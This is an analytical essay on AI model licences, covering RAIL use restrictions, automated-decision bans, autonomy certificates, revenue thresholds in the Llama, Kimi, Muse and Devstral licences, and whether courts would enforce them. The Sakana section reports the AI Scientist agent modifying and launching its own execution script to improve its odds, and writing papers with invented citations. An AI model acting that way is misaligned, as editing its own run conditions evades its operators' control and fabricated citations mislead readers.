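The RAIL Initiative offers three main types of licence. An OpenRAIL allows free use and redistribution, including for profit, as long as the restrictions stay attached. A ResearchRAIL lets people modify the work but limits its use to academic and research purposes. A plain RAIL may add other terms about who can use the work and how. Letters at the end of the name show what the licence covers, so the M in OpenRAIL-M stands for "model".

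Among Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), only the research version is tiered like Waymo's licence. One example is the AI Pubs RAIL, which researchers can use for work they publish at conferences run by AAAI, an association of AI researchers. An OpenRAIL, by contrast, applies the same permissions and bans to a university lab and a fleet operator with 200 delivery robots.

### What counts as a fully automated decision

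Item (h) on BigScience's list forbids "fully automated decision making" that "adversely impacts an individual's legal rights" or "creates or modifies a binding, enforceable obligation". BigScience does not define any of these phrases.

The second situation is broader than it looks because it can apply even when nobody is harmed and no individual is involved. For example, if a company's software agent orders printer paper without anyone's approval, the agent has made a contract. The table shows how the clause applies to this and some other cases, in which nobody approves the action unless the table says so.

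| Deployment | Under item (h) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits office's system stops a claimant's payments | Forbidden | The claimant loses a legal entitlement |
| A lender's system approves a loan and issues the contract | Forbidden | The contract binds both sides |
| The same system refuses a loan | Unclear | Applicants usually have no legal right to a loan |
| A purchasing agent orders printer paper | Forbidden, if read literally | The order is a contract |
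| A clerk approves each decision to stop benefits | Probably allowed | A person takes the final decision |
| A delivery robot drives along a pavement | Not covered | Steering does not change anyone's rights or obligations |
| A coding agent deletes its owner's files by mistake | Not covered | The owner's legal position is the same as before |

The lender clearly breaches the clause by automatically approving an application, but perhaps not by automatically refusing one. An automatic refusal could still breach one of the separate bans on discrimination, but the applicant would need to show more than that a machine made the decision.

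The BigScience clause applies only to "fully" automated decisions, so a system with a human in the process falls outside it. The clause sets no standard for what the human must do. A clerk who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has little more than a minute for each. BigScience probably didn't have that kind of review in mind, but the text does not exclude it.

The restriction on automated decisions mostly doesn't cover machines that can physically hurt people. If a robot hits a pedestrian, the law of negligence creates the obligation to pay compensation, and the robot has hardly "decided" on it, though a lawyer might argue that the robot created the obligation. The ban on unlawful use helps a little more. If a city requires a permit for pavement robots, running one without a permit also breaches the licence, but the licence adds no restriction in a city that has no such requirements.

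In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues compared seven licences and found a clause on automated decisions in three of them. Only the licence for Meta's Llama 2 banned activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm. The team also interviewed four developers who had used such licences. One, a roboticist, said that AI in physical machines needed terms against destroying people or property, which other licences did not include.

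None of BigScience's 13 items requires a test. A benefits office remains bound by item (h) even if it shows that its system makes fewer mistakes than its clerks, and the robot's operator does not have to provide any evidence.

### How many models carry these licences

RAILs spread quickly at first. According to McDuff and colleagues' 2024 paper, 209 model repositories on Hugging Face had one in September 2022, about 1 per cent of those with any licence. The figure rose to 4,035 (10 per cent) by January 2023 and 41,700 (24 per cent) by January 2024, when only Apache 2.0 was more common. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, so many of the most popular models used other licences.

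In the latest available count, on 12 June 2025, the Critical Science Reading Group found 77,022 models under OpenRAIL-type licences. That is nearly twice as many as in January 2024, but the site had grown much faster. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence, and puts the OpenRAIL-type share at 12.1 per cent, against 61.5 per cent for open source licences. The paper describes adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models, but the share had roughly halved since January 2024.

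The counts also overstate how many developers chose these terms. Anyone who fine-tunes a model under an OpenRAIL has to keep the restrictions, and the simplest way is to reuse the licence. In the 2025 count, 28,613 models were under the CreativeML version, written for the image generator Stable Diffusion. (That version leaves out two of BigScience's bans, on undisclosed machine-made content and on impersonation.)

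Some prominent developers have switched between licences with use restrictions and open source ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from a licence with restrictions to an open source one and back again. McDuff and colleagues attribute such switching to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

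### The licence generator and the missing tools

The 2025 paper also studied a website that generates custom RAILs. A user chooses the research-only, open or plain type, then selects what the licence should cover: a model, source code or an application. The generator inserts ten compulsory restrictions and offers 15 optional ones. The generator went online on 13 March 2024, and the researchers collected their data on 16 May 2025, leaving out licences that were obviously tests.

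The analysis covers 308 licences. Users chose the research-only type most often, and about half of them customised the restrictions. More than half of the licences covered models. Nearly half covered source code, which slightly surprised the researchers because earlier RAILs had mostly covered models and their end uses.

Restrictions on deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most popular. Users were least likely to choose restrictions on activities that risk death or bodily harm. McDuff and colleagues think this is because few people can imagine a text generator killing someone, and they expect more users to choose these restrictions as robots spread. One project that used the licence generator was already a set of models for autonomous driving.

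These results show what people who want a RAIL put in it. They are weak evidence of how many developers want one, because the users found the website themselves and 308 is tiny compared with the number of models on Hugging Face. The results also don't show whether anyone obeys the licences.

The paper calls for tools for checking compliance but does not test any. Programmers check compliance with open source licences by scanning code automatically, reviewing it by hand and relying on others to report violations. A scanner can detect licensed code in a product, but usually not what the customer does with the product. McDuff and colleagues suggest fingerprints, which let a developer recognise a copied model, watermarks, which mark a model's output, and a public forum for reporting violations. They expect some developers to try instead to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks.

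Item (h) would be one of the hardest restrictions to check with these methods. A watermark might show that a model wrote the letter stopping someone's benefits. It would not show whether a clerk read the case first. For that, the licensor would need the office's records, and BigScience's licence gives no right to inspect them. (A later section covers what researchers have measured about breaches.)

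### Grading releases by risk

The ImpACT licences from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute, came in versions for low-, medium- and high-risk models and datasets. According to the 2024 comparison by McDuff and colleagues, all three versions carry use restrictions. The medium-risk and high-risk versions add conditions on distributing the original material, and the high-risk version also adds conditions on derivatives made from it.

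ImpACT's extra condition on medium-risk material limits how people distribute it more than how they operate it. A company that runs a medium-risk model on its own computers isn't distributing it, so the condition would not affect the company even if the model acted unattended. The ordinary use restrictions might apply, because ImpACT is one of the three licences with a clause on automated decisions.

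AI2 released Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models, under an ImpACT licence and later moved it to ODC-By, an open data licence. According to the 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues, this enabled AI2 to release its OLMo models, which it trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0, so AI2 probably made the change at least partly to make the licences compatible. It would have been hard to let people use the models for any purpose if restrictions on the training data might also apply to the models. Anyone who grades a component, such as a dataset, by risk would face the same problem, because they assign the grade before knowing what will be built with it.

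### Disclosure for papers written by a machine

The Tokyo company Sakana AI makes the AI Scientist, an agent that generates research ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes up the results. Version 2 has its own licence, the AI Scientist Source Code License. Anyone who publishes material the system produced must disclose the AI's authorship, according to the blog post *AI Scientist-v2*. A directory entry on ecosyste.ms lists the original AI Scientist under Apache 2.0, which has no such rule, so Sakana apparently added the requirement later.

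An experiment with the agent shows why disclosure matters. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers written by the agent to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that an AI had written some submissions but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's acceptance threshold. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three papers, because they did not want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosure.

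The licence therefore allows the agent to work unsupervised but requires disclosure when the results are published. Disclosure protects readers and reviewers, who might otherwise trust an invented citation, one of the faults Lu and colleagues report. It does not limit what the agent does while running. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* describes the agent modifying and launching its own execution script to improve its chance of success. The blog post explains that version 2 can start processes, access the web and install packages, and that Sakana's instructions warn users to run it in a container, isolated from the rest of the computer. A user who ignores that warning still meets the disclosure duty by labelling the paper correctly.

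### Permission by level of autonomy

Others have proposed limits that depend on how independently a system acts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that an agent following a fixed workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need rigorous safety checks. Without this distinction, regulators would restrict some agents needlessly or leave others dangerously under-regulated.

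*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme, with five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. With an insurance claims agent, for example, a claims handler at level 1 plans the work and asks the agent for help. At level 2 the two divide the work. At level 3 the agent leads but consults the handler about difficult points. At level 4 it prepares the payment and waits for the handler to approve it. At level 5 it makes the payment itself, and the handler can only read the logs or press an emergency off-switch.

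Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. They propose that an outside body, such as a government agency, non-profit or company, should issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer of the claims agent would submit a working copy and an "autonomy case" arguing, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below level 4. The body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer later gave the agent a tool for editing customers' policies, the certificate would need renewing.

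Certification would make the developer show evidence to an outsider before deployment, which no RAIL requires. But the evidence concerns supervision, so a level 4 certificate would confirm only that the agent waits for approval. The agent could still recommend paying the wrong person. Feng and colleagues intend the autonomy case to support a separate safety case, not to replace it.

In the proposed test, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, a person gives it gradually more help until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. The test has no clear level for an agent that acts alone, never asks for help and often fails, which is the case where safety matters most.

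The difference between levels 4 and 5 can also be small. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous poses similar risks to one that needs none. They leave open how to stop bored users from approving everything, the same problem that arises with the benefits clerk.

A licensor could build the certificates into a licence, for example by freely allowing use up to level 3 and requiring a certificate above that. Nobody appears to have adopted the certificates, in a licence or elsewhere, and Feng and colleagues don't name any organisation that had agreed to issue them. The levels have had some influence as vocabulary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, uses them to classify agents.

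### Whether standard clauses would help

Critics complain that the use restrictions are vague and that the licences are incompatible with one another. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) calls the Open RAIL-M text vague, but accepts that a credible legal threat can deter people who read the terms and could be caught. The RAIL Initiative's explanation of the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* also relies on deterrence, and leaves any enforcement to the licensor's discretion. But the terms do little to deter a lender who cannot tell whether they forbid refusing loans automatically.

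The second complaint has become more serious as licences have multiplied. A developer who combines models under two RAILs will probably have to obey the stricter set of restrictions. One developer interviewed for the 2024 paper said it was difficult "to know the difference between license A and B".

McDuff and colleagues respond by proposing "standardized customization", in which developers would choose restrictions from a menu of clauses with fixed wording. For the paper they sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. The engineering body IEEE has since published a standard that McDuff and colleagues hope will make the licences more consistent. They already see signs of convergence. One is that most licences share at least 10 per cent of their two-word phrases with at least one other, though that is a small overlap.

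Standard wording would save lawyers from comparing near-identical clauses, and an interpretation of one licence would help with the others. The wording could still be unclear. If every licence used the phrase "fully automated", licensees would still be unsure whether it covered decisions that a clerk has one minute to review. Licences could also still vary widely, since a menu of 15 optional clauses allows 32,768 combinations.

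Somebody would also have to decide what each standard clause permits. The 2024 comparison puts BigScience's medical ban under a heading with exceptions for accredited systems, supervised internal research and oversight by medical professionals, but BigScience's own text has none of these. With the exceptions, a hospital could use a model once it had shown that the system deserved accreditation, whereas BigScience's text would forbid that use regardless of the evidence.

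The Critical Science Reading Group points out that version 3 of the GNU General Public License forbids people to add further restrictions. A developer whose project includes code under that licence may therefore be unable to release the whole project under a RAIL, however the RAIL is worded.

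## Language models, from research-only access to revenue thresholds

In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA language models only to researchers it had approved. By late 2026 several of the strongest downloadable models were free for most businesses, and mainly large companies that sell access to models had to ask permission. Over the same period developers began building these models to run as agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software. The changes to the licences have mostly concerned whom they charge, and the requirements for someone who lets an agent run unsupervised have changed very little.

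### LLaMA's application form and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running the models under an open source licence, but sent the weights only to people who applied for them. Meta considered applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories case by case. The licence for the weights allowed only non-commercial research.

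About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through file-sharing software. Meta asked websites to take down copies and links. By mid-March programmers had the smallest model running on laptops.

The application form controlled only who got the weights from Meta. People who downloaded leaked copies did not have Meta's permission to use them, but they had not accepted Meta's terms either, much like the shuttle company that downloads a detector trained on Waymo's data.

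Meta also used the form to assess who the applicant was. Researchers did not have to show Meta how a system built on LLaMA behaved, and approval would have revealed little about that. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA.

### What Llama 2 changed

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed commercial use from the start. However, companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users had to request a licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion.

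The test counts users only in the calendar month before the model's release. A start-up that passed 700 million users two years later would not have to ask Meta for permission to use that version. Meta counted users of all products of the company and its affiliates, whether or not the products used Llama, so the rule excluded almost no one except a handful of internet companies. Meta kept the threshold for later Llama models. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, it does not apply to anyone who receives the model from another licensee as part of a finished product.

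According to Fortune (2026), the Llama family gave Meta influence over other developers, while rivals earned more by selling access to their models. Llama 2's licence prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. Meta relaxed that rule in 2024 but required the names of models improved this way to begin with "Llama".

The other large change was an acceptable-use policy, a list of use restrictions that forms part of the licence. In Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the list. Llama 2's version bans activities that risk death or bodily harm, and its examples include operating critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. (Another example is military use, which did not stop Chinese researchers from building a military chatbot on Llama, as GZERO Media's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese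 military researchers* reports.)

The machinery ban addresses the dangers of unsupervised robots more directly than BigScience's clause on automated decisions does. It applies to companies of every size, and to supervised systems as well as unsupervised ones. If a pavement robot counts as a transportation technology, a university lab that approves each manoeuvre would breach the policy, as would a fleet operator. Under the policy, neither could lift the ban by testing the robot.

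This item does little to restrict agents that work only with software. An agent that adjusts the pumps at a waterworks is operating critical infrastructure, but one that pays a company's suppliers isn't, so it could do that job badly without breaching the item.

The policy also requires licensees to tell users about "any known dangers" of a system. This is the closest the Llama licences come to requiring evidence of safety, but it gives companies a reason not to test their agents, since a company that has never run a test may have no known faults to disclose.

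### Kimi K3's terms for companies that host models

Moonshot AI's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required large products to display the model's name. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 under a new licence that reserves some uses. The licence, published with *Kimi-K3*, grants rights almost as broad as the MIT licence's but sets two conditions for larger companies.

The first applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business or has an affiliate that does. Moonshot defines this as giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, that gives them "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes finished products in which the model only powers particular features, and services that only pass requests to models hosted elsewhere. If the company and its affiliates together took in more than $20 million over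 any 12 consecutive months, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 "for any commercial purpose".

The condition therefore depends on what else the corporate group does, and can require an agreement for uses that have nothing to do with hosting. For example, a telephone company with billions in revenue might have a small subsidiary that rents out access to other developers' models. The company would then need an agreement before putting Kimi K3 in a help assistant for its own customers. An airline of the same size with no hosting business could build the same assistant without an agreement.

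The second condition is the naming duty from the Kimi K2 licence, with the same thresholds. (A later section covers the dispute over Cursor's use of an earlier Kimi model.)

Neither condition applies to people who use the model through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosting partners, so the telephone company could avoid the agreement by buying access from a partner. Internal use is exempt too, provided outsiders don't get the model, its outputs or its "underlying capabilities". This exemption covers an agent that tidies a company's own spreadsheets, but not one that writes to customers. It resembles the production test in the Business Source License, but matters only to companies that would otherwise be subject to one of the two conditions.

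Moonshot doesn't ban any specific uses, but users must obey the law. It disclaims liability for the software and for "any output and results therefrom", which would cover an agent's mistakes as well as a chatbot's.

Moonshot kept these terms for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the same two conditions with the same figures, changing only the name to display.

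### Muse Spark Open and Meta's two kinds of terms

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for coding, agents and "long-horizon tasks". In one of Meta's trials, an agent built on the model fixed bugs and added features in a real iPhone app. In another, it operated a video editor from start to finish, reviewing footage frame by frame. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) says the model is intended for developers whose agents manage work "with minimal human interaction".

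Both trials ran entirely on local hardware. Meta says two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. A small office can therefore run it without a cloud company that might notice something going wrong.

Meta says only that the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. According to Financial Express, if a business and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over the past 12 months, the business must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before offering the model, or "derivative outputs", through an API or a hosted service. Smaller companies and academic researchers can use it without paying. Developers may also train smaller models on its outputs, which Llama 2's licence did not allow.

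Meta's figure matches Moonshot's, but if this account is right, Meta reserves a narrower use. The telephone company would need a licence from Meta to sell access to Muse Spark Open, but perhaps not to use it in its own help assistant. The phrase "derivative outputs" makes the second point less certain, because a customer might receive the assistant's answers through a programming interface.

The new terms would also catch far more companies than Llama's did, because many cloud businesses take in $20 million a year and very few companies have 700 million users.

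Meta does not use the threshold for all its current models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Meta promotes Glimmer for agents that manage a person's schedule, draft replies and organise files, and says such an agent "needs deep access to your context". Meta thus gave its freest terms to a model meant to read people's correspondence. The licence has no condition about private data, which suggests that access to such data did not determine Meta's choice of licence.

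### Non-commercial and permissive licences compared

Some developers still reserve all commercial use. The Chinese company MiniMax forbids commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending*. The licence apparently carries the label "MIT-style", although the MIT licence expressly allows people to sell copies.

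Mistral has defined the boundary between research and commercial use more precisely. Its Research License, used for its Large 2 model in 2024, does not allow a company's employees to use the model in their daily tasks, nor does it allow any testing intended to generate revenue. Waymo, by contrast, lets a technology company's researchers experiment on internal systems as long as the purpose is research.

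For Devstral 2, a model for coding agents released in December 2025, Mistral replaced restrictions based on purpose with a revenue limit. Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (2026), a programmer's collected notes on such terms, quotes the clause. The licence gives no rights to anyone whose company or employer took in more than $20 million worldwide in the preceding month. That equals $240 million a year, 12 times Moonshot's or Meta's limit. But the restriction is also much broader, because it rules out research and internal use and covers modified versions, whoever supplies them.

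An engineer at a large bank therefore could not use Devstral 2 under this licence for a hobby project at home. The university from the delivery-robot example has an income of $500 million a year, or about $42 million a month. If a university counts as a "company", its researchers would have no rights either, so a licence meant to charge big businesses could exclude the people research licences were written for.

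The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for its models, would let the bank, the engineer, the university and even a company selling access to the model use it. Apache 2.0 has somewhat longer conditions about notices and patents but also permits every purpose. Mistral chose Apache 2.0 for Devstral Small 2, the smaller model in the same release. Both models power coding agents, so the difference in terms probably reflects what Mistral thought it could charge for.

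### A chat host and a bookkeeping firm

Two invented companies show how far these thresholds are from a test of supervision.

The first is a cloud host that sells access to a language model through an API. It has two million users and revenue of $300 million a year, or $25 million a month. Its customers use the model for an office chat assistant that can't open files, send messages or run programs. An employee reads every answer and decides what to do with it.

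The second is a bookkeeping firm with eight staff and annual revenue of $2 million. It runs 50 agents on its own computers. Each agent logs in to a client's email and accounting system, matches invoices to orders, updates suppliers' bank details and schedules payments. Nobody approves individual actions, and the staff look at a summary on Fridays.

| Licence | Chat host | Bookkeeping firm |
|---|---|---|
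| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Must sign an agreement with Moonshot | Free |
| Muse Spark Open, as Financial Express describes it | Must notify Meta and sign a licence | Free |
| Devstral 2 | No rights under the public licence | Free |
| Llama 2 and later Llama models | Free, with banned purposes | Free, with banned purposes |
| MiniMax M2.7, as Old Zhang's AI Learning describes it | Needs written permission | Needs written permission |
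| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Free | Free |

Under all three $20 million thresholds, the host must ask permission but the bookkeeping firm does not have to. Yet a person reads the chat assistant's answers before any error in them can take effect, while an agent that acts on a forged email could send several clients' money to a thief before anyone reads the summary.

MiniMax's licence requires a bookkeeping firm that runs AI agents to ask permission because the firm earns money, not because the agents act autonomously. A volunteer who ran the same agents unpaid for a dozen charities might not need permission, depending on how MiniMax defines commercial use.

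If the firm's revenue grew to $30 million, it could still use Kimi K3 without an agreement with Moonshot, because it sells bookkeeping and the model only powers features of that service. It would need an agreement if it let clients send their own instructions directly to the model through a programming interface. That change might increase human supervision, if the clients checked the results.

The thresholds make some sense, since a host with many customers can spread a model's fault further than a small firm can. If customers gave the hosted model tools and let it act alone, the host would be serving thousands of unsupervised agents. But the licences count the host's revenue the same way whether its customers run agents or only chat with the model.

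### Why developers charge the hosts

Training a large model is expensive, but a host that downloads the model pays only to run it and can then compete with the developer's own paid service. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $15 per million output tokens.

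Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run it on their own equipment because of the cost. Large cloud companies are therefore the main route to business customers, and Moonshot has sought a share of their revenue. It has reportedly signed revenue-sharing deals with smaller platforms, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International said in July that it had one. A revenue threshold in the licence gives Moonshot leverage in negotiations, whereas under the MIT licence a cloud company could decline to pay.

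The market for open-weight models is growing quickly enough to make this worthwhile. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, whose gateway routes developers' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 7 per cent of that traffic in December 2025 and 56 per cent in August 2026. Developers who use a gateway are probably more willing than most to switch models, so the share across all businesses may be lower.

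Not charging small users also makes commercial sense. They would pay little, and negotiating with thousands of them would cost more than it earned. Some will build tools that make the model more useful, or grow into paying customers. Financial Express describes Meta's open weights as a "developer magnet" and says the threshold is meant to stop cloud competitors from profiting freely from Meta's research.

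### Pressure from permissive rivals

A developer can impose restrictive terms only if users don't have an equally good model without such terms. In April 2025 Willison judged that Llama's licence had become "much more of a liability" for Meta, because strong competitors had appeared and the terms were just restrictive enough to make someone choose another model. By July he considered the best open-weight models to be Chinese. Z.ai had released its models under the MIT licence, and Alibaba its Qwen models under Apache 2.0.

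Meta's choice of Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer fits this account. Constellation Research attributes Meta's return to open weights to the rising cost of running AI and to companies' wish to control their own models. NVIDIA moved in the same direction when it adopted the permissive OpenMDW licence.

But developers have tightened some licences despite competition. Moonshot went from a naming duty to a compulsory agreement within about a year, as its models improved. Meta put a threshold on Muse Spark Open two months after releasing Glimmer without one. Old Zhang's AI Learning says Chinese developers are generally retreating from free commercial use, and adds that Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only as an online service, with no weights to download. These few cases suggest that developers tend to restrict the models they expect people to pay for, though DeepSeek is a large exception.

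A host choosing between Muse Spark Open and a DeepSeek model has to weigh any difference in quality against having to negotiate with Meta. The bookkeeping firm doesn't face this trade-off, since both models are free for it. Competition over licences therefore pushes developers to relax the terms that hosts dislike, but gives them no reason to add a safety test for small firms. A developer that added one would risk losing those firms to a rival without one.

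### No evidence of safety before agents run

None of these licences requires evidence of safety before a licensee lets agents run unsupervised. The Kimi K3, MIT and Apache 2.0 licences contain no such term, and Devstral 2's revenue-limit clause concerns only money. Llama's policy bans some dangerous uses outright but does not require tests of other uses. For Muse Spark Open, neither Meta's announcement nor Financial Express's account of the terms mentions any evidence that a user must produce.

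Moonshot and Meta could ask about safety when a large host applies for an agreement, and might require the host, for example, to watch for agents that break into other systems. But the published terms don't commit them to this, and the bookkeeping firm would never take part in those discussions.

Before release, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was publishing the weights. It also tested the model for the most severe risks and reported that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own framework. This is useful evidence about the model as Meta shipped it, but much weaker evidence about the bookkeeping firm's agents, which have clients' passwords and authority to pay bills, and which the firm may have fine-tuned on its own records. Meta encourages this kind of customisation, and the firm does not have to repeat the tests afterwards.

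Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity data from its training. The released model solved 81 per cent of the problems on the xdev-bench-hard test, compared with 90.5 per cent for the unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre. The reduction is modest, and someone with suitable data might be able to train some of the skill back in. Still, it affects every copy, including those held by people who have never read the licence. Removing the data does not protect the bookkeeping firm's clients, because an agent that already has their passwords can put their money at risk without hacking anything.

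## Whether a court would enforce the boundary

A licensor that wants to stop a reserved use can try copyright, contract or patent law. These cover different acts and bind different people, so a court may enforce a term against a university that accepted it but not against someone who has a copy of the same file and never agreed to the term.

No court appears to have ruled on a licence for an AI model. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had asked a court for damages or an injunction (an order to stop) over such terms, though some had suspended users' accounts. The closest pending lawsuit, discussed in Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), is over the use of licensed data for AI. Proskauer advises licensors to name uses such as fine-tuning individually instead of relying on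 general words. Predictions about model licences therefore rest on older, mostly American cases about software, telephone listings and photocopying.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright protects what a human author creates. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think most model weights don't qualify. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone instructing a commissioned artist, and refuses copyright in the result. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training at least as well. Weights also work like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and US copyright does not cover procedures.

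A developer could answer that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

The developer might have a stronger claim over the training data. US copyright law protects a collection of facts if somebody selected or arranged them creatively. Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping everything available on the internet qualifies, but they are writing about large language models. Waymo recorded its own footage, then selected and labelled the clips, so a court could well find that some of its dataset is protected.

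A copyright claim would help Waymo against somebody who copies its video clips, but much less against a shuttle company that downloads a detector trained on them. To count as a derivative work, the detector would have to be substantially similar to the clips, and a file of numerical weights rarely resembles street video.

Copyright probably covers the code a developer supplies for running a model, but users can often run the same weights with other software.

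The European law firm Schoenherr also warns that copyright may not always be available to enforce model licences, because a training program, not the developer, determines a model's parameters. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (Sousa e Silva, 2024) considers whether a separate EU right, which protects investment in databases, could cover weights. One obstacle is that the right applies to collections of independent items that people can consult one by one, and a single weight means nothing on its own.

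### Whether the weights contain other people's works

Courts have said more about whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. ITLawCo's *Getty v Stability* predicts that later disputes will depend on whether a model reproduces a particular work.

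A week after the London judgment, the Munich I Regional Court took a different view, holding that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were present in the models as copies. The same court issued a preliminary ruling on 31 July 2026 in a case against the music generator Suno. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) takes that ruling as a warning to developers to check the model file for copyright risks, as well as the training data and outputs.

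Whether or not a model contains the works it was trained on, the developer gets little help in enforcing a licence. If a model contains a song, the songwriter has a claim, but the developer still has no rights in the song. Henderson and Lemley consider whether a developer could get round this by training a model to memorise text the developer owns, then claiming copyright in the model as a store of that text. They doubt that any company would try this, because doing so would endorse the argument that authors are using against AI companies.

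### Conditions and promises

Even if a court accepted that copyright covers the weights, the licensor would have to show that breaking the particular term infringes copyright. Two American appeals courts have explained when breaking a licence term does.

In the first case, Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that published free software for programming the chips in model trains. A competitor, Matthew Katzer's company, copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the record of changes that the licence required. The trial judge thought this might be a breach of contract but not copyright infringement, and refused an injunction.

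In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit set aside the district court's decision. The licence allowed people to copy and modify the files "provided that" they met its requirements, and under California law those words usually create a condition. A user who does not meet a condition has no permission, so the copying infringes. The difference between a condition and a contractual promise mattered because the software was free. The parties admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages for breach of contract, so without an injunction Jacobsen could have won and received nothing.

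The second case, the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), resembles a dispute over a robot because it concerned a ban on unattended operation. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. MDY told customers on its website that they could eat dinner or go to a film while Glider played. The game's maker, Blizzard, prohibited such bots in its terms of use.

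Blizzard argued that Glider's users infringed its copyright each time they played. A computer copies a program into its memory to run it, and the court agreed that players needed Blizzard's licence to make that copy. But it treated the ban on bots as a promise, or covenant, which a copyright owner can enforce only under contract law. Nothing in the terms made the licence depend on obeying the ban, and under Delaware law, which governed the terms, courts prefer to read an unclear term as a promise.

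The court also required a link between the breach and one of the rights that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distribution. It gave the example of a licensee who may make one copy of a book and promises not to read the last ten pages. The licensee infringes copyright by making a hundred copies, but only breaks a promise by making one copy and reading to the end. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011) calls this link a "nexus". The court feared that without it, software companies could turn any conduct they disliked into infringement, because every program copies itself into memory when it runs.

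A licensor can deal with the first problem by writing "provided that" in front of the term. The nexus is harder to supply, as these examples suggest:

| Term the user breaks | Does the breach involve a right reserved by copyright? | Likely claim, if copyright covers the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Include the licence when sharing the weights | Yes, distribution | Infringement, if the term is a condition |
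| Do not fine-tune the model to remove its refusals | Probably, since fine-tuning makes a modified version | Infringement, if the term is a condition |
| Do not switch off the separate filter program | Doubtful, since the model itself stays the same | Breach of contract |
| Do not run the robot unattended | Doubtful, for the same reason as with Glider | Breach of contract |

Automatic termination, which NVIDIA used in its guardrail clause, might still let a licensor claim infringement. The licensor would argue that the first unattended trip ended the licence, so every later loading of the model into memory was copying without permission. The argument is logical, but it would turn any broken promise into infringement after a short delay, which the Ninth Circuit was trying to prevent.

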